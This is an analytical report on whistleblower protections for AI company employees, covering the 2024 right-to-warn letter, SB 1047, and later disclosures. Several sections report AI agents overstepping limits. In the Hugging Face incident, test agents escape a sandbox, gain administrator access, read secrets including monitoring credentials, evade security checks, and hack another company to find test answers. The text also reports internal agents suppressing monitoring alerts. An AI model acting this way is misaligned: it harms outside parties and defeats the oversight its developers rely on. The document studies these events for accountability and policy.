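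But suppose the board replies to the tester on day 29 that it has studied her result and considers the safeguards adequate, and she is sure it is wrong. The letter does not settle whether a process fails only when nobody answers or also when the answer is wrong. Under the first reading she must keep quiet, while under the second any employee who loses an argument may publish. Saunders leans towards the employee, since he thinks companies should avoid punishing someone who goes public claiming that the process has failed.

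Principles 3 and 4 are also in some tension. Saunders reads principle 3 as letting employees publish most confidential information without waiting for other processes to fail, so the waiting requirement in principle 4 would matter mainly for trade secrets. A reader of the letter alone could reasonably conclude that all confidential information must go through the anonymous process first. The difference is large for a company deciding whether to sign.

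### Objections from OpenAI, its staff and the press

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. A Google spokesman declined to comment.

The hotline met part of the second principle, but a company hotline and a company committee both keep concerns inside the company. The signers had complained that they could speak only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Staff also had reason to doubt internal channels because Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about security.

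Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, made a more substantial objection in posts that thezvi reproduces. He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection has to exist, but he thought the signers wanted to give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He also thought that disclosing a frontier developer's confidential information could itself be dangerous, however good the motive.

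He also worried about trust. By his account, company leaders had long allowed and even supported public talk about the risk of catastrophe, as long as staff did not disclose confidential information. He worried that if safety researchers reserved the right to break that rule, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the people best placed to notice a danger would hear about it later or not at all.

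Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She said colleagues had brought her into launch discussions because they wanted her view on ethical concerns, knowing she might delay or stop the launch, and that they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience suggests that teams will tolerate someone who objects inside the company, but it does not address Achiam's fear about colleagues who might later publish what they had heard.

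"Carte blanche" overstates what the signers asked for. The disclosure had to concern risk and reveal no more than necessary, and if an adequate internal process existed, it had to have failed first. Achiam would have preferred a policy covering discussions of risk without confidential material, which is roughly the first principle alone. Warnings under such a policy would be easy to dismiss when the reasons for them were confidential. Kokotajlo already had the freedom to discuss risk in this way after refusing to sign the exit agreement, but he still could not give his reasons in full.

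thezvi, who was sympathetic to the signers, accepted the first three principles and thought the fourth went too far. He preferred to leave the rule against disclosure in place and rely on people to break it, and take the consequences, when the stakes were high enough. He did think it reasonable to ask that companies not sue or blacklist someone for raising the alarm, even if they could still fire them. That would be a workable compromise for a former employee with savings. For someone whose income or visa depends on the job, dismissal may be enough of a deterrent.

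Other critics asked why the signers had revealed so little. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton wrote that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. The only specific complaint he found from Kokotajlo in the accompanying New York Times story was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Newton also thought such letters gave little detail about what safe development would look like in practice. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a response from a machine-intelligence safety centre at Northwestern University, complained that the signers wrote about contracts instead of explaining the dangers.

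The signers could answer that their contracts prevented them from saying more, and Newton himself offered this as a possible explanation. It is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it, because they cannot tell whether a confidentiality agreement is concealing anything serious.

It also cannot explain every signer's silence. Nanda said he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, his previous employer. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AI this powerful had to earn public trust, and he did not want the letter to single out OpenAI. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a 'Right To Warn' About Looming Trouble* likewise attributed the departures from OpenAI to unease about the company's processes, not to a secret, unsafe breakthrough. So the letter is weak evidence that anyone had found a serious danger by June 2024. The case for the principles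 does not depend on such a discovery, since employees would need the protection before they made one.

### The August letter on SB 1047

Politicians soon took up parts of the letter. In July five senators asked OpenAI whether it would commit to not enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). The demands came closest to becoming law in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047.

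The bill was mainly about safety. It applied to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. These developers would have had to publish a safety and security protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

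OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. The letter was from Jason Kwon, who three weeks earlier had assured the senators that OpenAI staff could report to any government agency. He argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government because they affect national security and competition with China. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, but did not discuss its whistleblower clauses.

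Saunders and Kokotajlo replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly, and that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by its lobbying. They argued that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful AI regulation and could override a state law if it ever did. They added that most of the bill's requirements matched voluntary commitments OpenAI had already made, and that the bill would oblige companies to show the public they were keeping such commitments.

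They also partly answered Newton's complaint by giving specifics. They wrote that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 prematurely in India, in violation of its own safety procedures, had claimed strict security controls despite a major breach, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They linked to press coverage of these points, so the letter drew attention to facts already public more than it revealed new ones. That is consistent with the two authors still being bound by confidentiality.

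According to Digital Trends, OpenAI told Business Insider that it strongly disagreed with Saunders and Kokotajlo's "mischaracterization of our position" and repeated its argument for federal rules. The pair contrasted OpenAI's conduct with that of Anthropic, which had asked for changes to the bill and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of those changes.

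### The bill's whistleblower clauses

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made it illegal for a developer to stop an employee from giving certain information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or to retaliate against one who did. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was violating the bill's safety requirements or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law".

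Those last words would have closed much of the gap that left employees unprotected when they reported something dangerous but legal. The tester in the earlier example could have reported her result to the Attorney General without first working out which statute the company had broken. She could also have reported it before release, because the clause on dangerous models did not depend on release. The bill's main safety duties, such as adopting a safety protocol, applied before a company began to train a model. Further duties applied before it used the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, which would include most internal deployment.

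The bill dealt with several other weaknesses in existing law:

- It covered restrictions imposed through "terms and conditions of employment", and not only those in company rules and policies.
- It protected contractors, and even unpaid advisers, who worked on assessing or managing critical risks.
- An employee could ask a court for a temporary order against the employer, without waiting for the end of a case that might take years.
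- Developers had to tell staff about their rights, either through notices in the workplace or in writing every year.

Employees could report anonymously within the company if they believed in good faith that the developer had broken the law, made misleading statements about its safety protocol or failed to disclose known risks to staff. The developer had to update the employee who reported every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it also had to share each report with the officers and directors whose conduct was not in question, so a manager could not easily have kept an awkward report from the board.

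Broad-Cavanagh, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*, credits the bill with "notable steps" towards what the June signers wanted. It met some of their demands much more fully than others:

| What the June letter asked of companies | What SB 1047 would have required |
|---|---|
| No contract or loss of vested benefits to punish risk-related criticism | No employment terms blocking protected reports to two state offices; nothing about criticism in public |
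| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | An anonymous internal route with monthly updates; protected reports to two state offices; no independent body |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public, with trade secrets protected | No equivalent |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other routes fail | No equivalent, though the two state offices could publish a redacted complaint |

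The power to publish complaints was a cautious substitute for the fourth principle. The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could release a complaint if either decided that the public interest required it, after removing confidential information and anything likely to endanger public safety. An official would have decided whether the public should hear the warning, whereas the June signers had wanted to leave that decision to the employee as a last resort.

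The bill also covered fewer kinds of danger. Saunders had defined a risk-related concern as any argument that a system is causing or could cause harm. Under SB 1047, a concern about a lawful model that spread misinformation or treated job applicants unfairly would not have qualified, because the harm fell far below the threshold. The clauses also did not mention former employees, whom OpenAI's exit agreements had bound.

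Saunders and Kokotajlo still supported SB 1047. Eleven weeks after signing a letter that asked companies to tolerate public disclosure, they praised the bill for "only protecting disclosures to government officials", which they saw as part of a careful balance with intellectual property. The two positions are compatible because a company can promise more than the law requires. But their support suggests they preferred securing a legal right to warn officials to holding out for a right to warn the public.

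### The veto and later appeals

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. According to Broad-Cavanagh, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, wrote to Newsom on 9 September to support it. Eight days later Saunders submitted the right-to-warn letter to Congress as an appendix to the *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024).

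Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it regulated models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on large models even for basic functions, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that it might have to act without Congress.

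Newsom did not mention the whistleblower clauses. Broad-Cavanagh's title describes the veto as a rejection of whistleblower protections, and it had that effect because a California governor cannot sign only part of a bill like this one. But Newsom's main objection did not apply well to those clauses, which would have let an employee of a covered developer report a dangerous model of any size, including one too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

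Senator Wiener responded in a statement from his office that the industry's voluntary commitments are unenforceable and rarely turn out well for the public. The same criticism applies to the promises the June signers requested.

The veto left open whether whistleblower protection should come as part of a safety law or on its own. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had told the same Senate hearing as Saunders that the need for protections "goes hand in hand with other rules". Broad-Cavanagh explains that when no rules govern AI development, employees struggle to know whether the law protects their objections. SB 1047 was meant to solve this in two ways, by creating safety duties that a company could violate and by protecting reports of danger even when the company had violated no duty. The second part could have been a separate, short bill with no thresholds, audits or shutdown requirements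 for Newsom to object to.

California later enacted whistleblower protections in another AI safety law, SB 53. Employees meanwhile made broader demands of the federal government. In July 2026, about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies petitioned it to regulate AI (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). A month later, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argued that the employees who see AI's risks first still cannot speak freely.

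## Why short-timeline forecasters expect the public to learn late

The demand for a right to warn depends on an argument about who will know what, and when. In full, it has five premises:

1. Companies use their most capable AI systems internally before they release them.
2. What the public can see therefore lags behind what exists.
3. No other source reliably closes that gap, whether victims, investigators, independent evaluators or mandatory reports.
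4. Insiders can recognise a danger.
5. Insiders can warn others early enough for someone to act.

If all five hold, insiders are the main source of early warning about dangerous AI.

Someone can accept that the public lags behind and still think an employee's warning is useful but not essential, because a victim or a regulator would have raised the alarm anyway. The argument therefore depends largely on how good these other sources are.

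A delay in informing the public matters more when timelines are short. Suppose a company tells the public about its systems *d* months late, while its research moves *m* times as fast as it used to. The public is then unaware of *d* × *m* months of progress, measured at the old pace. With a one-month delay, that is one month of progress if *m* is 1, but ten months if *m* is 10. People who expect AI to automate AI research expect *m* to rise, so they worry about delays that would hardly matter in another industry.

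### The Ball and Kokotajlo proposal

People on both sides of the SB 1047 debate share this worry. Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about the bill, and still did after Newsom vetoed it. About two weeks after the veto, they published a joint proposal in Time, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that the most advanced research was increasingly happening inside OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, which rarely published it. All four companies said they wanted democratic decisions about AI policy, but the public cannot deliberate about systems it has never heard of. Ball and Kokotajlo thought companies could conceivably build world-changing systems "more or less entirely in secret", and that the status quo was already closer to this than they would like. Only the companies, and perhaps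 top American government officials, might then know about such systems.

They proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

- A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it got there. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
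- Companies would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- Companies would publish their safety cases, meaning their reasons for thinking a model will not cause a catastrophe. They could redact sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve the result.
- Employees would get whistleblower protection, with the final text of SB 1047 as the starting point.

The first three measures would make the public less dependent on insiders by requiring companies to disclose information themselves. Whistleblower protection would then mainly help to catch companies that failed to do so. It would still matter, because under the first measure each company would judge for itself whether it had reached a capability worth announcing.

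Kokotajlo has since become less confident that disclosure is enough. In 2024 he and Ball called transparency "the key to making AI go well". His group's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, has the United States and China agree to make their AI research highly transparent to each other and to delay superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything). The scenario also includes an American "AI Transparency Act of 2027". Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the act would matter but would leave the companies racing.

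Without such a slowdown, superintelligence arrives in the scenario in 2030, the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo expects it sooner. He also said it may be a mistake that nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China, because he now thinks serious domestic regulation would make a deal more likely.

In the interview, Kokotajlo found the AI employees' July 2026 petition "really encouraging", partly because, by his account, OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. The petitioners wanted the government to be able to slow AI development, and they used their standing as insiders to support that policy. Doing so requires no confidential information and carries much less legal risk than disclosing a secret.

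### Secrecy in AI 2027

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month and describes in detail how the public might fall behind. Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant it as a forecast. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AI as capable as the scenario describes, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario is good evidence of what short-timeline forecasters expect, but it can't show that real companies behave this way.

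In January 2027 OpenBrain is training Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's algorithmic research. The safety team finds that an escaped Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to other servers and evade detection. OpenBrain decides not to release it, citing the danger, though it also wants to focus on its own research. Only the immediate team, the company's leadership and security staff, a few dozen government officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do.

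OpenBrain does brief the White House and the Department of Defense, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could still stop it. Others learn much less:

- OpenBrain had promised to share models with the UK's AI Safety Institute before "deployment", but had defined the word to mean external deployment. The British government therefore hears nothing about models that OpenBrain uses only internally.
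- In May a defence contract starts to require security clearances. OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some staff, including people sympathetic to AI safety, "for fear that they might whistleblow".
- Outside evaluators get a model for testing one week before its release in July. It is a smaller version of the model that OpenBrain has used internally since March.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is making about a year's algorithmic progress every month by June. AI 2027 estimates that overall progress is only about five times as fast as it would be without AI, because computing power still grows at its usual rate. At that speed, a six-month delay in informing the public would hide about two and a half years of ordinary progress. The wider public stays largely unaware of the danger until an employee leaks a memo.

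The dismissals show a weakness in relying on insiders. If a company expects particular employees to speak out, it can remove them from the project before they learn anything worth reporting.

### Whether competition forces early release

One objection is that AI companies are under too much commercial pressure to hold back their best models. Rivals are close behind, investors want revenue, and a model that nobody outside the company can use earns nothing directly. If competition pushes companies to release each model within weeks, the public learns about it soon after insiders do, and insiders have less to reveal.

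*AI 2027* partly accepts this. Early in the scenario, rivals match OpenBrain's public model, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which it had been using for its own research. Competition prompts another release in July 2027, when other American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. But this time OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is cheaper and weaker than the model it keeps for itself. It only needs to sell something better than its rivals can offer to win customers.

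On this reasoning, how late the public learns depends on the size of the leading company's lead. "AI 2027" puts the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, so OpenBrain could hold back a model for about that long without losing sales. If the leading companies were only a few weeks apart, none of them could wait long, and the objection would be much stronger.

The incentive to release models would weaken again if using a model became more profitable than selling it. A company that can speed up its own research with a model has reason to use its computing power for that and to keep the model from competitors who could use it the same way.

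### What companies have kept in-house

The real companies do have unreleased models. Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 includes one called "Model 2". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests good reasons for holding it back: it might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help other developers move faster.

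Anthropic told the public about Model 2 voluntarily, and no employee had to leak it. But its report described the situation as of 15 July, so the information was about a month old when readers saw it.

By about 26 June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal research model that it never meant to release. Because the model had broken into another company, the public learned of it before OpenAI shut it down on 25 July. OpenAI at first called it a "pre-release model" and explained a week later that it was only a research prototype.

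That model was undergoing tests, which is a little different from internal deployment, but there is evidence of problems there too. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools and little human direction.)

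These cases support the premise that companies use stronger models than they sell, but are weaker evidence about how long the head start usually lasts. At the current pace of research, one month of internal use would be a minor problem, while six months could be a serious one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside look at this gap so far. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to non-public data so it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

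METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing the research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this is several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The scenario's multipliers have to be converted for this comparison because they count only better algorithms. Its authors assume that algorithms supply about half of all progress and computing power the rest. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress doubles when algorithmic progress triples, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. In the scenario, Agent-2 triples algorithmic progress in January 2027, three months after the period METR assessed. This probably overstates the real figure slightly, because METR did not attribute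 all of the acceleration to AI.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information before METR published. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and explain which findings depended on the redacted material. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, which makes it harder to accept the conclusions on trust.

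METR also found that Anthropic's public account had been a little too reassuring. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

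The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters more when a company has a threshold nearby. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is the difficulty with Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal to let a company decide when it has reached a capability worth announcing.

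A similar disagreement had arisen in May, when METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and insufficiently detailed questions. The report also drew on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

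METR's work is evidence both for and against the argument about insiders. The public learned in early November, without a whistleblower, how fast research at Anthropic had been moving in October. Mowshowitz thought the result was consistent with the companies' own statements and with extrapolating from visible progress. So outsiders can follow the general pace of AI progress fairly well.

Outsiders still cannot check most of the evidence, but a whistleblower would be a poor remedy. Companies would call most of the missing material trade secrets, and an employee who published it might help other developers speed up. The main conclusion was also already public. Insiders have more to add about conduct, such as managers ignoring an alert, because nobody can extrapolate that from a benchmark.

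### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The public learned of the incident without a whistleblower, so it is a useful test of whether other sources can replace insiders.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in a sandbox that was supposed to have no open internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. Agents found flaws in Artifactory, reached the internet and looked for the answers to the test, which they inferred might be on Hugging Face.

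Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in a training run reach the internet through Artifactory. An OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and agents leaving each other messages. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and decide they need not stop the run. |
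| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out Artifactory. Staff find that agents have gained administrator access and take the service offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it. It does not know whose model was responsible. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems. |
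| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials and realises that its agents were probably the attackers. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, including the warning signs from May and June. |

Before it made the connection, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face once, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report dates this inquiry to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

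In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report's chronology partly supports both accounts. OpenAI's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, but the company needed the exchange with Hugging Face to establish what the agents had done outside it.

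### What came out without a whistleblower

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to warn the public, three days after the attack ended. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and later published its own detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in the evidence, so they might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help.

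Hugging Face's announcement is strong evidence against the claim that the public would hear nothing without insiders. But a victim can only report harm it has already suffered. Fifty-one days before the announcement, some people at OpenAI knew that agents were getting onto the internet, and the public did not learn that they had noticed until three months later. Hugging Face is also a technology company with a capable security team. When OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services, OpenAI found many of the details in its own review and committed to notifying the service owners.

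Some dangerous behaviour has no victim outside the AI company. The agents read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If they had stopped there, only OpenAI could have disclosed it.

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, which is how outsiders know about the May observation and the June decision not to stop the test. In it, the company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed within weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The timing suggests that the publicity around Hugging Face prompted these disclosures, though the companies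 might have made them anyway.

Independent evaluators added a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour only between 7 and 13 July. They found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies and put less effort into avoiding humans. This period left out the May observation, the June alert and the days OpenAI spent working out what had happened. That may be reasonable for a study of how the models behaved, but it meant that nobody independent was examining how the company had responded to its warnings.

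METR's wider work also depends on companies' permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR, the companies had no editorial control over the public report but could approve which non-public evidence went into it.

Investigators with legal powers learned more about the number of incidents. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. OpenAI then acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, only 27 of which it had made public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total does not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

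California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate containment. Bonta wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. He alleges that OpenAI and third parties have since found similar attacks by the company's agents on databases of widely used code, public information websites, and foreign government databases holding health information.

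OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI company had identified. It said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta alleges that, even under subpoena, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and supplied mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. An employee could tell investigators which records exist and which incidents were serious. The investigation also began only after the attack had become public, so it could hardly have given early warning of it.

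Mandatory reports could arrive sooner, because a company must file them whether or not anyone outside has noticed a problem. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a company places a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was never placed on the market. The duty might still cover the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model that was also involved. In the United States, where some states have their own reporting laws, Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, and 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

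Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to go further and make companies publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. If such a law had been in force and had covered internal tests, outsiders could have read the records of the May breakout. Under the rules in force that summer, they had to wait for OpenAI to describe it.

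## Whether insiders would recognise a danger and be believed

An employee can see a warning sign without recognising it. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet and traced an alert to a test run, but let the run continue. They knew more than anyone outside the company and still misjudged what they saw. An employee who does recognise a danger then has to convince people who cannot see the evidence, and how hard that is depends on what the warning is about.

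### Three kinds of warning

| The warning concerns | Example | What the employee needs | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | A model can plan a cyberattack; a thief has copied its weights | Test results, logs or direct observation | Repeat the test, inspect the logs, ask the victim |
| Misconduct | The company skipped tests it had promised | The promise, and proof of what the company did instead | Compare the two; question other staff |
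| A judgement | The company is moving too fast | Reasons, and ideally a record of good predictions | Ask others with the same access; wait for the predictions to come true or fail |

Facts are the easiest to check, provided the company or a court lets someone look. But a test score alone does not show whether there is a danger, so the employee also has to say what score would be worrying and why.

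An allegation of misconduct can fail because people disagree about what the company promised. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. By his account, senior management insisted that Google would not cave, and Google later signed quietly. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, maintained that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". Outsiders can find out whether Google signed, but whether it broke a promise depends on the wording of the principles and the terms of the contract. Managers' spoken assurances are even harder to prove.

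Someone who has worked on many launches may notice that people are taking less care, even though nobody has broken a rule. That could be the most valuable warning, but it is also the one listeners must take most on trust, because no document can prove that a company is moving too fast.

Real warnings often mix facts with judgements, and confirming the facts can make the judgements seem better supported than they are. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). These are factual claims about what people believe, and two serving employees backed them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% within the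 next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, said that more senior employees were more concerned (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

Their posts are good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues accurately, but much weaker evidence that the colleagues are right. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later.

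### William Saunders's testimony

Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He said that for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

Saunders was well placed to know this, but he gave no dates and did not describe the security holes. That was sensible at a public hearing, but it left outsiders unable to check his claim. The senators could have asked OpenAI for its security reviews or questioned some of the other engineers. The public evidence for his claim is indirect. Leopold Aschenbrenner had also complained to OpenAI's board about security. In 2026, OpenAI's agents easily read its stored secrets, which suggests that its internal controls were still weak two years after the hearing but cannot confirm what Saunders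 saw.

Saunders also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour, and that the leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, had resigned after struggling to get resources. Three weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of about 30 staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence) remained. He put this down to people "individually giving up". The count supports what Saunders said about departures but doesn't show why each person left.

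Saunders's main judgement was that AGI could plausibly arrive "in as little as three years", which would be September 2027. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He pointed to the company's new o1 model, which could win a gold medal in a computer science competition that its predecessor would have failed to qualify for. The date has not yet passed, and even if AGI has not arrived by then, that would hardly refute his claim, because he said only that it was plausible.

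He thought there was a real risk that OpenAI would miss dangerous capabilities in future models. The Hugging Face attack only partly supports this concern, because OpenAI was testing for the right ability but failed to contain the agents that had it.

Saunders asked for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for whistleblowers, and outside testing before and after deployment. Twelve days later, Newsom vetoed the California bill that would have provided some of these. Nearly two years later, Congress had still not passed a whistleblower law for AI employees.

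### The resignations of 2026

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argued that AI companies were racing to build systems that improve themselves, and that humanity might not survive the result. Most of this was his judgement, and the incidents he cited were already public. As an insider, he could add that many of his former colleagues were terrified. He also thought it was "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He did not give a list of near-misses, which would have made this a very strong warning.

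Benton's most testable claim was that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his argument that outsiders heard about the Hugging Face attack only because the agents got out onto the public internet. OpenAI soon gave him better evidence when it admitted to California that it had made public only 27 of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. METR's later assessment of Anthropic also fits his claim that progress was accelerating, but Anthropic had let METR look and publish, so the public was not completely uninformed.

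Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team at about the same time. He too joined METR, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ifeng's Chinese news report *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports that he warned AI could cause "immense harm" within five years. He had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%. His examples, such as models colluding and breaking into companies, were public and mostly came from other developers, so his warning revealed little about Google.

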